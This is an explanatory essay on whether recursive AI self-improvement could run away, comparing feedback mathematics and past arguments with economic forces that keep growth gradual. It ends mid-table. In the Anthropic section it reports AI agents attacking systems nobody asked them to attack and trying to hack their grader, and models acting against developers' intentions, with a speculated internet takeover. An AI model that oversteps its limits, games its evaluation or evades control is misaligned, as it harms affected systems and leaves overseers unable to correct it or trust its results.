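# Runaway feedback in AI self-improvement compared with the steadying forces of ordinary economic change

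## Feedback, stability and kinds of growth

AI systems now carry out part of the research that produces the next AI systems, so a gain in AI can speed up the gains that follow. Some researchers think this loop could accelerate progress until no one can forecast or control it. Others expect it to face the same forces that have kept most technological and economic change gradual, such as ideas that get harder to find and inputs that stay scarce.

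Loops of this kind are not new. Better chips have long run the software that engineers use to design still better chips. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) suggests that AI may differ in how much of the work it could take over. As AI systems replace people on more research tasks, each software advance speeds up a larger share of the research behind the next one. The dispute is therefore mostly about how strong the feedback is, and much of its vocabulary comes from engineering, economics and mathematics, which sometimes use the same words to mean different things.

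### Thermostats, microphones and the number 1

The control-engineering textbook *Feedback Systems* (Åström and Murray, 2006) defines feedback roughly as two or more systems influencing each other. For example, when a room cools, its thermostat turns on the heater, which warms the room until the thermostat turns the heater off. This is negative feedback, in which a change causes effects that shrink the change. Economists explain a stable market in the same way. CORE Econ's textbook unit *Economic dynamics* describes how people pursuing their own aims respond to a disturbance in ways that reverse it.

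In positive feedback, a change causes effects that enlarge it. If someone coughs into a microphone near its own loudspeaker, the loudspeaker plays the cough, the microphone picks it up, and the amplifier sends it round again. Whether the sound grows or fades depends on how much of it returns to the microphone.

Suppose the cough has size 1 and each trip round the loop returns it at half its previous size. The contributions are 1, ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on, which add up to 2, so the feedback doubles the original disturbance and then dies away. If each trip returns 0.9 of the previous size, the total is 10, and at 0.95 it is 20. For any returned fraction r below 1, the total is 1/(1 − r), so small differences in r matter a lot when r is near 1. At exactly 1, every trip adds the same amount and the sum grows without limit. Above 1, each return is larger than the last, and the sum grows faster and faster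 until some outside limit stops it. In a real hall, the howl stops getting louder when the amplifier reaches full power.

Positive feedback below 1 therefore amplifies a disturbance without running away. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of catastrophic AI risks, applies the point to AI research, arguing that a feedback structure does not by itself determine the law of growth. Negative feedback does not guarantee stability either. Åström and Murray warn that badly applied feedback can make a system oscillate or even run away. A mild example is a room that keeps overshooting its set temperature because the thermostat responds slowly.

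### Three growth curves

AI progress differs from a cough in that it has no resting level to die back to. It grows anyway, and the feedback changes how. A simple equation covers the main cases. Let AI capability be $x$, starting at 1, and let it grow each year at the pace

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = 0.5\,x^{p}.$$

The exponent $p$ is an elasticity, meaning the percentage change in one quantity caused by a one percent change in another, with other things held fixed. Here, one percent more capability makes progress $p$ percent faster.

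| Year | $p$ = 0.5 | $p$ = 1 | $p$ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 1.78 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 2.72 | 4 |
| 3 | 3.06 | 4.48 | 16 |
| 3.5 | 3.52 | 5.75 | 64 |
| 4 | 4 | 7.39 | infinite |

After one year the curves are hard to tell apart, but their growth rates, meaning the pace divided by the level already reached, diverge. All three start at 50% a year. With $p$ at 0.5, the rate falls to 33% by year two and 25% by year four. Capability still rises by more each year, but the pace increases proportionally less than the level. With $p$ at 1, the rate stays at 50%, which is exponential growth. With $p$ at 1.5, it reaches 100% in year two and 200% in year three.

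In the third case, capability reaches infinity at year four because each quadrupling takes half as long as the one before. Capability takes two years to go from 1 to 4, one year to go from 4 to 16, and half a year to go from 16 to 64. Continued forever, these times add up to four years, so infinitely many quadruplings fit into that period. Growth that reaches infinity at a finite date in a model is called singular growth.

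A small disturbance divides the curves in the same way. If a lucky discovery on the first day raised each curve by 10%, the lead three years later would be about 6% where $p$ is 0.5, still 10% where $p$ is 1, and 51% where $p$ is 1.5. The last curve would also reach infinity about ten weeks sooner.

### What "stable" can mean

People on different sides often mean different things by "stable" and "unstable". A stable system may be one that returns to a fixed *level*, as the heated room does, one that returns to a steady *growth rate*, or only one that never *blows up*, meaning that it never reaches infinity in finite time.

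Steady exponential growth passes the last two tests and fails the first. An economy that grows at 2% a year doubles in about 35 years and never returns to its earlier size, yet economists call such a path stable because a good or bad year doesn't change the long-run growth rate. They call it balanced growth when the main economic quantities all grow at constant rates. An engineer who defines stability as a return to a set point would be equally right to call the same path unstable.

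When $p$ is 0.5, the growth rate drifts towards zero if nothing else changes. If the pace of progress is also proportional to the number of human researchers, and that number grows by 10% a year, the growth rate of capability settles at 20%. Negative feedback then returns it to 20% after a disturbance. For example, if a lucky discovery pushes capability ahead, further progress becomes harder relative to the effort available, and growth dips until the number of researchers catches up. Economists have found a similar pattern across much of industry. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) summarises evidence from agriculture to semiconductors that the elasticity is well below 1, so steady progress has needed ever more research effort.

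There are also kinds of growth between a steady rate and a blow-up, and Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, argues that the usual equation hides them. In that equation the pace of progress is a power of capability, so any rise in the growth rate makes capability infinite in a finite time. Ord shows that under other equations the growth rate can rise forever without this happening, for instance when the pace is proportional to capability times its own logarithm. A variant fitted to the example above, replacing $x^p$ with $x(1 + \ln x)$, reaches about 5.6 after two years, 32 after three and 595 after four. At year three it is twice as high as the curve that becomes infinite, though it stays finite at every date.

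So avoiding a blow-up is only slightly reassuring. It is also probably the wrong thing to argue about, since Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to reach infinity. The models stop fitting before then, because of physical limits or, in Ord's analysis, because the generation time (how long one turn of the loop takes) cannot shrink to zero. The practical question is how far the steep part of the curve rises before it starts to flatten.

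### Loop strength

So far $x$ has stood for "capability", which has no single agreed scale. Most economic models use algorithmic efficiency as a stand-in, meaning how little computation is needed to reach a given level of AI capability. Cunningham and colleagues report that better algorithms cut the training computation needed to match GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about two and a half each year. But Ord points out that a model built on efficiency describes an "efficiency explosion", and that intelligence may behave differently.

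The standard equation for efficiency, $A$, given research effort, $E$, is

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda}.$$

One percent more research effort raises the growth rate of efficiency by $\lambda$ percent. One percent more efficiency, with effort unchanged, lowers that growth rate by $\beta$ percent, because the easy discoveries have already been made. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of hardware, making AI systems one percent more efficient to run lets the same machines run one percent more of them, so research effort also rises by one percent. The extra effort raises the growth rate by $\lambda$ percent, while the greater difficulty of further discoveries lowers it by $\beta$ percent.

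Loop strength is the ratio $\lambda/\beta$, which divides what a gain in AI adds to the pace of further progress by what rising difficulty takes away. The exponent $p$ in the worked example combines the same two numbers by subtraction, as $1+\lambda-\beta$. Both measures equal 1 when $\lambda$ equals $\beta$, and they go above or below 1 together, but their values can otherwise differ. With $\lambda$ at 1 and $\beta$ at 0.5, $p$ is 1.5 and loop strength is 2. With $\lambda$ at 0.75 and $\beta$ at 0.25, $p$ is still 1.5 but loop strength is 3. The two measures are easy to confuse because Ord writes $r$ for the exponent, while Chan and colleagues write $r$ for the ratio.

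Research is not fully automated, and Cunningham and colleagues derive a version that does not assume it is. In their model loop strength is the product of three elasticities:

- the returns to research, the percentage gain in algorithmic efficiency that one percent more research effort eventually produces;
- the response of research effort to more capable AI;
- the response of AI capability to better algorithms.

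A weak link lowers the whole product. If the product exceeds 1, acceleration becomes self-sustaining, meaning that the growth rate of AI capability keeps rising with no increase in human labour, computing hardware or other outside inputs. Their rough calibration puts the present loop below 1 but getting stronger.

When the loop strength is below 1, the microphone arithmetic applies almost unchanged. If the elasticities stay constant and outside inputs grow steadily, a loop strength of one half doubles the growth rate of efficiency that those inputs can support, and a strength of nine tenths multiplies it by ten. AI could therefore make AI research dramatically faster while growth still settles to a steady rate, which disappears only when the loop strength reaches 1.

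*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) details another way in which speed and loop strength are separate. Its model has the same threshold, with small gains fading over successive development cycles when loop strength is below 1 and compounding when it is above 1. More money, hardware or researchers can speed up progress without changing loop strength. In the worked example, raising the coefficient from 0.5 to 5 while keeping $p$ at 0.5 brings capability to 36 after two years, against 4 for the self-amplifying curve, and keeps it ahead until the middle of the fourth year. Until then, someone comparing only the heights of the two curves would pick the wrong one as the runaway. A single measurement of loop strength is also not enough to predict later growth, because the elasticities can change as AI improves.

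### Rival uses of "recursive self-improvement"

Recursive self-improvement means AI systems contributing to the research that produces better AI systems, with or without human involvement. This is close to Ord's usage, which covers everything from slight help to full automation, and includes feedback loops that die out as well as those that explode. Many people use the term more narrowly. In a note, two researchers at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, distinguish three uses. Elon Musk and the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy apply the term to any feedback from AI to AI development. Nathan Lambert, also an AI researcher, reserves it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic reserve it for an AI system that can autonomously design and develop its own successor.

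*Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026), a collection of quotations going back to 1965, includes a later piece in which Clark separates a "maximalist" form, in which an AI autonomously builds its successor, from a "prosaic" one, in which AI laboratories see a compounding speed-up in productivity. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, found that the technical literature uses labels such as "self-refine" and "self-evolve" for fundamentally different ambitions, from a model that revises its own answers to one that conducts AI research.

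Full automation and a loop strength above 1 are separate conditions. Fully automated research can still slow down if ideas get harder to find faster than the AI workforce improves. The mathematician I. J. Good did not address this possibility in 1965 when he wrote that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow from machines able to design better machines. Loop strength can also exceed 1 without full automation. In Burtsev's model, the loop depends on how much of each AI contribution survives testing and reaches the next system. That share can be high with people still involved, or low in a highly autonomous process whose output keeps failing its checks.

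"Intelligence explosion" has a similar problem. Its core meaning is a very rapid rise in AI capability driven by AI improving AI, and Chan and colleagues use it that way, for years of progress made in months or less. Cunningham and colleagues reserve it for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time. Suppose the curve with $p$ at 1.5 hits a ceiling at 64, three and a half years in. By then a quadrupling takes six months, down from two years at the start. Chan and colleagues could reasonably call that an intelligence explosion, but it doesn't meet the stricter definition because capabilities stay finite.

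## The view that AI self-improvement could run away

I. J. Good gave the runaway argument its classic form in 1965, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good argued that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Many quotations leave out that condition. Good wrote at the start of the paper that human survival depends on building such a machine early.

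As Ord points out, Good's argument implicitly relies on the process repeating. One AI makes a second, the second makes a third, and each is better at making AI than the one before. Good did not say how much better each would be or how long each would take to build.

### Two early calculations

In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, Ray Solomonoff (1985), who worked on the mathematical theory of machine learning, tried to quantify the feedback in AI self-improvement. At the time, the cost of computation was halving about every four years. Solomonoff reasoned that once there were as many artificial computer scientists as human ones, the halving time would fall to two years. Cheaper computers would then let the same budget buy more artificial scientists, and the next halving would come sooner still.

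Solomonoff wrote this as two equations. Let $c$ be the size of the computer science community, human and artificial, with today's human community as 1. Let $x$ be the computing power that a dollar buys, $R$ the rate of spending on artificial scientists, and $a$ a constant that fits the four-year halving:

$$\frac{dc}{dt} = R\,x, \qquad \frac{1}{x}\frac{dx}{dt} = a\,c.$$

Spending and cheap computing enlarge the community, and a larger community makes computing cheaper faster. With any positive spending, $c$ reaches infinity at a finite date. If a year's spending could buy the equivalent of the whole human community at the starting price, that date is about four and a half years away. With a tenth of that spending it is 11 years away, and with a hundredth it is about 21 years away, which is less than five times as long as with the full amount.

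Solomonoff warned that an infinite result usually means the equations have stopped being valid, so he settled for an estimate of "at least 100" times growth in the 11-year case. He compared the shock of even that much growth to receiving a century of novelties, including relativity, cars, aeroplanes, nuclear weapons and computers, in a single year. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes a similar prospect, with a century of technological progress in a few years.

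In a message to a futurist mailing list, Yudkowsky (1996) derived infinite computer power with less algebra. Computer power doubles every two years when human researchers do the work. If the researchers are instead programs running on those computers, it doubles every two years *as they experience time*. After the first doubling they think twice as fast, so the second takes one calendar year and the third takes half a year. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to four years, so computer power becomes infinite four years after the programs match human researchers.

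### The step Good called unquestionable

Yudkowsky was answering the economist Robin Hanson, who had objected that getting smarter might become harder so quickly that smarter beings take *longer* to improve on themselves. The objection is sound, so Good's conclusion doesn't follow from his premise.

Suppose each machine can always design a better one, but the gains shrink. The first successor is 10% better, the next 5%, the next 2.5%, and so on. Improvement never stops, yet no machine in the line is ever more than about 21% better than the first. Or suppose that every successor is a full 10% better but takes twice as long to design as the last, starting at one year. The tenth successor arrives after more than a thousand years and is 2.6 times as good as the original. In both cases every machine does what Good said it would, and nothing explodes. (Human intelligence would still be left behind,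 but only because Good defined the first machine as far superior to any person.)

Yudkowsky replied that a feedback loop in speed alone is enough to finish any task, however fast the difficulty rises. An infinitely fast researcher could finish any finite task, but the series reaches infinite speed only if each doubling of computer power takes the same amount of researchers' time as the last, which is the point in dispute. Hanson (1996) answered the next day that computer power is not the same as smartness, and asked for a more detailed argument for the doubling. Solomonoff's equations have the same gap, because they don't include any increase in difficulty.

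### The simplest version that includes rising difficulty

More recent models repair this. They also tend to put algorithms where Solomonoff and Yudkowsky had chips, because a laboratory can change its software without first building a factory. In the simplest version AI does all the research, and research labour equals hardware times algorithmic efficiency, $E = H \times A$. Twice as many chips run twice as many AI researchers, and so does software that needs half the computation for each one. Putting this into the standard equation for efficiency gives the growth rate

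$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = H^{\lambda}A^{\lambda-\beta}.$$

Efficiency now appears in its own growth equation, where the extra researchers ($\lambda$) speed up growth and the rising difficulty ($\beta$) slows it. The table shows how many months each doubling of efficiency takes when hardware is fixed, $\lambda$ is 1 and the first doubling takes two years.

| Doubling | $\beta$ = 0 | $\beta$ = 0.5 | $\beta$ = 1 | $\beta$ = 1.5 |
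|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 24 | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| Second | 12 | 17 | 24 | 34 |
| Third | 6 | 12 | 24 | 48 |
| Fourth | 3 | 8.5 | 24 | 68 |
| Fifth | 1.5 | 6 | 24 | 96 |
| All doublings together | 48 | 82 | no limit | no limit |

When $\beta$ is 0, the doublings follow Yudkowsky's series, which ends after four years. When $\beta$ is 0.5, discoveries get harder, but the series still ends, after just under seven years. When $\beta$ is above 1, each doubling takes longer than the last, and Hanson's objection holds.

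Someone who expects a runaway can accept that ideas get harder to find, and need only claim that the extra AI labour outweighs the extra difficulty. The long record of industries needing ever more researchers to keep up steady progress does not rule this out, because in a closed loop the progress itself supplies the extra researchers. The record is still evidence about the size of $\beta$.

### Yudkowsky and Bostrom on returns to intelligence

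In late 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky resumed the argument in a long exchange of blog posts. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* recounts that Hanson expected gradual change, with many people improving many technologies, as in the Industrial Revolution. Yudkowsky thought history was a poor guide because people had always used their discoveries to make further discoveries, but their brains had stayed the same. He argued that an AI that improves its own thinking should either stop improving or improve very rapidly, because steady growth would need diminishing returns of just the right strength.

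That is true in the table, where only $\beta$ at exactly 1 gives steady doubling, but the table describes a loop with no growing inputs from outside. If hardware or the number of human researchers keeps growing at a constant rate, any loop strength below 1 leads to steady growth without fine-tuning. Yudkowsky's argument is therefore strongest for an AI that no longer depends on the wider economy, and much weaker for a laboratory that buys more chips every quarter.

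*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) is more careful. It acknowledges that many people have come to "question Good's unquestionable" and treats the matter as an open problem about "returns on cognitive reinvestment", or how much more intelligent an AI becomes by using its intelligence to improve itself. It sketches a range of answers. At the pessimistic end, performance rises only with the logarithm of the work put in. An AI that puts in 1,000 units of work then gains 6.908 units (using natural logarithms), and if it adds that gain to its effort and tries again, it gets 6.915. In this case, millions of copies of a genius would achieve little more than one. In a middle case, AIs join the economy as additional workers and growth speeds up gradually. At the far end, an AI keeps gaining a lot from each round of improvement and becomes far more capable before the easy gains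 run out.

Yudkowsky's main evidence against the fizzle comes from human evolution. Evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, which is roughly what one would expect if each step in intelligence demanded exponentially more effort. Yudkowsky calls this version of the argument "incredibly oversimplified" in a footnote, and it concerns natural selection working on brains rather than a mind redesigning itself, but it does count against the most extreme fizzle. The evidence from computer chess is harder to interpret. Giving a fixed program exponentially more computing power raises its rating only linearly, which suggests a fizzle, but better programs have recently improved play much faster than better hardware has.

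In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom offered a simpler way to organise the question. He expressed the rate at which a system's intelligence rises as optimisation power divided by recalcitrance. Optimisation power is the amount of design effort going into the system, weighted by quality, and recalcitrance is how strongly the system resists being improved. Bostrom was concerned about the point at which the system itself starts to supply most of the optimisation power. If that power is then proportional to the system's intelligence, constant recalcitrance produces exponential growth. Growth is faster than exponential if recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises, for example because the AI discovers better ways to do research, and slower if recalcitrance rises. The ratio alone cannot show whether an explosion would happen, because nobody had measured either quantity. But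 it does show that rising recalcitrance is not enough to rule one out, since optimisation power could rise faster.

### How AI is supposed to differ from other technologies

People who expect AI self-improvement to run away have to explain why AI would avoid the slowdown that other technologies went through. They point to several differences, some more convincing than others.

Most technologies help to produce more of themselves. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, a November 2026 essay by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, calls this weak recursion, as when smiths used iron to make more iron and railways carried the materials for new track. In strong recursion, a technology plans and carries out the development of its own successor. As far as anyone knows, this has never happened. The essay finds plenty of evidence that AI is now in a weak loop but almost none that it is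 in a strong one, since people still choose most of the goals.

The comparison with the smith is reassuring only as long as people keep the smith's role. Better iron never gave a smith better ideas, so the smith's ability limited how much each improvement in iron could add. AI could take over the smith's role as well, though probably unevenly. Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?* notes that human coders may soon no longer need to write code, while an AI that can negotiate for a collection of undigitised scientific papers may be some way off.

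**AI researchers can be copied.** A human scientist takes two decades or more to raise and train. Solomonoff pointed out in 1985 that training the first very intelligent machine would be expensive but training the next would be very cheap, because one machine can pass its memory to another. In Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought suggests that today's biggest AI innovations may depend on only "double digits" of top researchers. A company whose AI matched those researchers could run thousands or millions of copies.

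This seems to be the most solid difference. Copying software is cheap today, and it removes the slow growth of the trained population as a limit on research, though each copy still needs chips to run on. How much the copies would add is less clear. Economists usually assume that doubling the number of researchers less than doubles progress, since people working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. Solomonoff guessed that doubling the machines would more than double progress. Two scientists can share only what they tell each other, while each part of one large machine can access all the information in the other parts.

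**A cycle can be short.** Building a chip factory takes years. An AI can rewrite software or rent more servers much sooner, and Yudkowsky's explosion depends on gains of this kind coming first. Under a policy adopted in November 2026, Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve later ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving itself*. A two-week delay would make little difference if each cycle took ten years, so the policy suggests a much shorter time scale. A short cycle doesn't make a loop self-sustaining, though. If every number in the table were divided by ten, the last column would still show a slowdown, but it would come sooner.

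**Little outside an AI company corrects its self-improvement.** A carmaker learns from its customers whether a new car is any good, and has to sell it to pay for the next one. An AI company can use a model in its own research before selling it to anyone, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview. *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production* explains how this could give one project a growing lead over its rivals. As its system becomes more intelligent, it gets better at raising its own intelligence, and outsiders might not notice early on because the process may need few outside inputs. The paper adds that the argument holds only if self-improvement is the fastest route to more capability.

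This is the weakest of the claims as a description of 2026. Frontier companies buy enormous quantities of chips and electricity, and Anthropic sold shares to the public in November. *Iron Makes Iron* describes the loop as limited by the capital its builders can raise. A narrower version of the claim is easier to defend. A company can learn from prices what more computing costs and what customers will pay for the result, but prices contain little information about whether anyone understands the next model well enough to control it.

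Yudkowsky adds that a capable AI, unlike iron, would look for a way around a shortage, perhaps by using less of the scarce input or finding a substitute. Economists expect the same of firms. Today's bottlenecks may therefore hold back such a system for less time than expected, although some, such as the time it takes to build a chip factory, may have no quick substitute.

### How Anthropic states the view in 2026

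In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Marina Favaro and Jack Clark are far less certain than Good. They write that an AI that can design and develop its own successor does not exist yet and "is not inevitable", but could arrive before most institutions are ready. A month earlier, Clark had put the chance of an AI fully training its successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60%, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

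Favaro and Clark's case depends on the view that ideas as important as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, come years apart. In their view, researchers spend most of the time in between making something bigger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Anthropic's internal figures suggest that its Claude models now do much of that work. Claude still lacks judgement about which problems to pursue and which results to trust, but Favaro and Clark think it may acquire this as it acquired other skills. Even if it never does, they expect progress to compound, because each person would direct far more work than before.

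They describe three possible futures. Progress could stall, which they consider unlikely. AI could automate most of the work while people keep setting the direction, which they think the evidence points to. Or AI could build its successors without people, and the pace would then depend on the supply of computing power and on how quickly AI finds more efficient algorithms. Even in this fastest future, a shortage of chips would still limit progress after human researchers no longer did.

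Favaro and Clark's greatest uncertainty about the third future concerns control more than speed. Today's models occasionally act against their developers' intentions. If such models build the next ones, Favaro and Clark warn, the faults could compound, "growing more frequent but less understood until we lose control of them". This is a second positive feedback alongside the one in capability, and it could do harm even if capability grew at a moderate rate.

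Some critics dismissed the piece as self-serving. Outlook Business' *Anthropic Says AI Can Build Itself, Asks Rivals to Slow Down* quotes David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, who accused the company of warning about disaster and then racing ahead. The AI researcher Gary Marcus called its talk of a pause before a stock market listing rhetoric that required no sacrifice. A commercial motive is a good reason to check Anthropic's figures, but it has less bearing on the argument, which Good and Solomonoff made decades before the company existed.

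By September the company's chief executive was describing the loop as already under way. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI had been "advancing drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI. Favaro and Clark had written three months earlier that recursive self-improvement had not arrived, but the two accounts differ largely in vocabulary. Favaro and Clark kept the term for a fully autonomous process, while Amodei applied it to the partial one. In the November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls the autonomous kind "full recursive self-improvement" and says that AI cannot yet build its successors without human help but could become able to in the near future.

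Amodei raises two concerns. The first is that the loop, "left unchecked", could outrun people's ability to understand and control AI systems. The second arises from an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program that was grading them. The damage was minimal, but Amodei worries about what a more capable swarm with the same faults could do. Amodei suggests that within 6 to 12 months, such a swarm might be able to take over the whole internet with a lasting network of hijacked machines. Speed matters because developers need time to find and correct such faults before the next, more capable system inherits them.

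Many people in the industry share the concern. OpenAI warned in 2023 that a burst of self-improvement "could outstrip our ability to anticipate and react", according to Transformer. Singh (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and Elon Musk publicly agreed with Amodei's essay. Fist and Khan, in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, count more than 1,300 employees of American frontier AI companies who signed a letter asking the government to help develop ways of pacing automated AI research. These people know the systems well, but they work in the few places where AI has sped things up most.

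Amodei's claim is easier to defend than Good's because it doesn't require infinite progress, or even a loop strength above 1. A loop below that threshold can still make progress several times faster, and safety research might fail to keep up. Evidence that the loop cannot sustain itself would therefore count heavily against an intelligence explosion but only partly against Amodei's claim. But faster progress since the summer is weak evidence about the strength of the loop, because more computing power can also speed up progress. *Iron Makes Iron* argues that every frontier laboratory has enormously increased the computing power it spends on running models, including for its own research. Some of the acceleration that Amodei attributes to AI may have come from that increase.

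## The view that economic forces will keep AI progress gradual

Income per person in the United States has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years. *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (Conversable Economist, 2026) quotes the economist Charles Jones, who points out that electrification, the internal combustion engine, antibiotics, semiconductors and the internet all arrived in that time, and that several of them made research itself more productive. Apparently none of them changed the long-run growth rate. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones thinks AI could eventually break this pattern, but only slowly. In slides for a talk of the same title, he also mentions a gloomier reading, in which the great inventions kept growth from falling below 2% and AI is simply the next one.

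A steady growth rate is surprising in an economy full of positive feedback. Economists have several explanations for it, but some apply better to AI research than others.

### Scarce inputs and rising prices

When an activity expands quickly, its suppliers can rarely keep up. Suppose AI companies double their spending on chips in a year when factories can make only 20% more of them. The average price rises by two thirds, and most of the extra money goes to chip makers as higher prices instead of paying for extra research. The next expansion then looks less profitable, so growth slows. Solomonoff's 1985 calculation left out this effect because it assumed that the price of computing doesn't depend on how much is bought.

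High prices also start to ease the shortage, because they make new factories worth building and give users a reason to get by with fewer chips. The shortage therefore slows AI progress for about as long as suppliers take to respond.

This kind of scarcity affects only part of the loop. The earlier table of doubling times held hardware fixed, with no new chips at all, and growth in efficiency was still runaway wherever $\beta$ was below 1. A chip shortage can stop a software loop only if finding better software takes more and more chips. That may well be true, since Cunningham and colleagues note that progress in algorithms has historically depended on growing computing power.

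### Harrod's knife-edge and Solow's answer

In 1939 the British economist Roy Harrod asked whether a growing economy would stay on a steady path, and found no reason why it should. Suppose people save 20% of their income and every unit of yearly output needs four units of machinery. If firms invest all the savings, capacity grows by 5% a year, so output has to grow by exactly 5% to keep the machines in use. If output grows by 6%, firms run short of machines and order more, which pushes demand up further. If it grows by 4%, machines stand idle and firms cancel orders, which pushes demand down further. Harrod's path is a knife-edge because positive feedback drives growth further from 5% in either direction.

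A second problem is that if the workforce grows by only 2% a year, the economy will run out of people to operate the new machines. Nothing in Harrod's model makes the 5% and 2% growth rates converge.

Robert Solow dealt with this second problem in 1956 by letting firms substitute capital for labour. When machinery grows faster than the workforce, each worker gets more of it, and each additional machine adds less output than the last. The amount of machinery per unit of output therefore rises from four towards ten. At ten, saving 20% of income adds only 2% to the stock of machinery each year, which matches the growth of the workforce. An economy that starts with too much machinery drifts back to ten from the other side. This is negative feedback, and it needs no planner. (Solow assumed that firms invest whatever people save, so he set aside Harrod's other worry, about firms misjudging demand.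 Market crises are partly about that.)

Solow's result is often taken to show that substitution makes growth stable, but it depends on substitution being limited. Extra machines add less and less because people have to work with them, and nobody can manufacture people. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, work out what happens if machines can do everything that workers do. Output is then

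$$Y = AK + BL,$$

where $K$ is the stock of machines, $L$ is the number of workers, and $A$ and $B$ are how much each produces. Once machines greatly outnumber workers, doubling them roughly doubles output. In the example above, the ratio would stay at four and the economy would grow by 5% a year with no growth in the workforce at all. If the machines also improved, the growth rate itself would keep rising. So a moderate ability to replace workers steadies the economy, while complete replacement removes the thing that steadied it.

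Land and minerals would still be scarce after full automation, but Trammell and Korinek consider this a weak constraint on growth, because natural resources account for less than 5% of income and the share is not noticeably rising. In their model, a fixed supply of land prevents the growth rate from rising forever. But with a land share of 5%, technology that improves by 1% a year would then support output growth of 20% a year, compared with about 1.5% today. Very few people would call that gradual, even though it is stable growth in the economist's sense.

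### Ideas that get harder to find

Growth models of the early 1990s implied that more researchers would mean faster growth. Jones pointed out in 1995 that the number of researchers had risen enormously in the twentieth century while growth had not sped up. He proposed the equation

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta L^{\lambda}A^{\phi},$$

where $A$ is the stock of ideas, $L$ is the number of researchers and $\delta$ is a constant. With $\phi$ written as $1-\beta$, this is the standard equation for algorithmic efficiency introduced earlier. If $\phi$ is below 1 and the number of researchers grows at a steady rate $n$, ideas settle at the growth rate

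$$g = \frac{\lambda n}{1-\phi} = \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\,n.$$

For example, with $\lambda$ at 1 and $\phi$ at −2, researchers have to grow by 3% a year to keep ideas growing by 1%.

The best-known evidence comes from computer chips. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) found that doubling the density of transistors on a chip now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The 2017 version put the annual fall in research productivity at 6.8% for chips, about 5% for crop yields and around 10% for the average firm in the sample. Across the American economy, research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while each unit of effort now contributes a forty-first as much to growth.

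These figures are strong evidence that $\beta$ is above zero, but the chip figures suggest that loop strength, $\lambda/\beta$, is above 1. Chip density grew by about 35% a year while research effort grew by only about 7%, so the ratio is about 5. If denser chips had increased research effort in proportion to their density, chip progress would have run away. The ratio would be lower if progress were measured by what people can usefully do with a chip instead of by transistor count, because progress would look slower. For the whole economy, the ratio is only about a third. Neither ratio is an estimate for AI research itself.

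Even a third may be enough if AI can replace workers. In Hear This Idea's *Tamay Besiroglu on Explosive Growth from AI*, Besiroglu, who studies the economics of AI, points out that growth in such an economy doesn't have to rely on ideas alone. Copying every factory and every AI worker roughly doubles output with no new ideas, so new ideas only have to add a little for growth to accelerate. The argument depends on AI that can do nearly all jobs, so it applies to a later stage than the automation of AI research.

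Philip Trammell questions what the Bloom evidence shows. His *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation* describes a rival family of growth models in which ideas about any given product need not get harder to find. In these models, a larger population invents more products, which spreads the extra researchers more thinly. Bloom and colleagues tried to rule this out by looking at single products, and found that research productivity fell there too. But entrepreneurs may abandon a product once it becomes too hard to improve and start on a new one. Falling productivity within each product would then be compatible with constant productivity overall.

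Trammell guesses that ideas getting harder to find explains most, but not all, of the slowdown. If the rival models are right, automation could have a weaker or stronger effect than Jones's equation implies. There may be a limit to how quickly anyone can improve a given product, since no research team could double the efficiency of an assembly line in five minutes. Growth would then still speed up after full automation, but relatively slowly. Or the economy may have wasted most of its research on near-duplicate products, and automated researchers that coordinated better could produce very fast growth without being smarter or more numerous than human ones. Trammell thinks the second possibility is much less plausible.

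### Weak links

Economists now rely most on an explanation based on the tasks that improve least. For example, a research project might need 100 hours of work, of which AI can do 90 and a person has to do 10.

| AI's speed on its 90 hours of work | Hours for the whole project | Overall speed-up | Human share of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as a person | 100 | 1 | 10% |
| 10 times faster | 19 | 5.3 | 53% |
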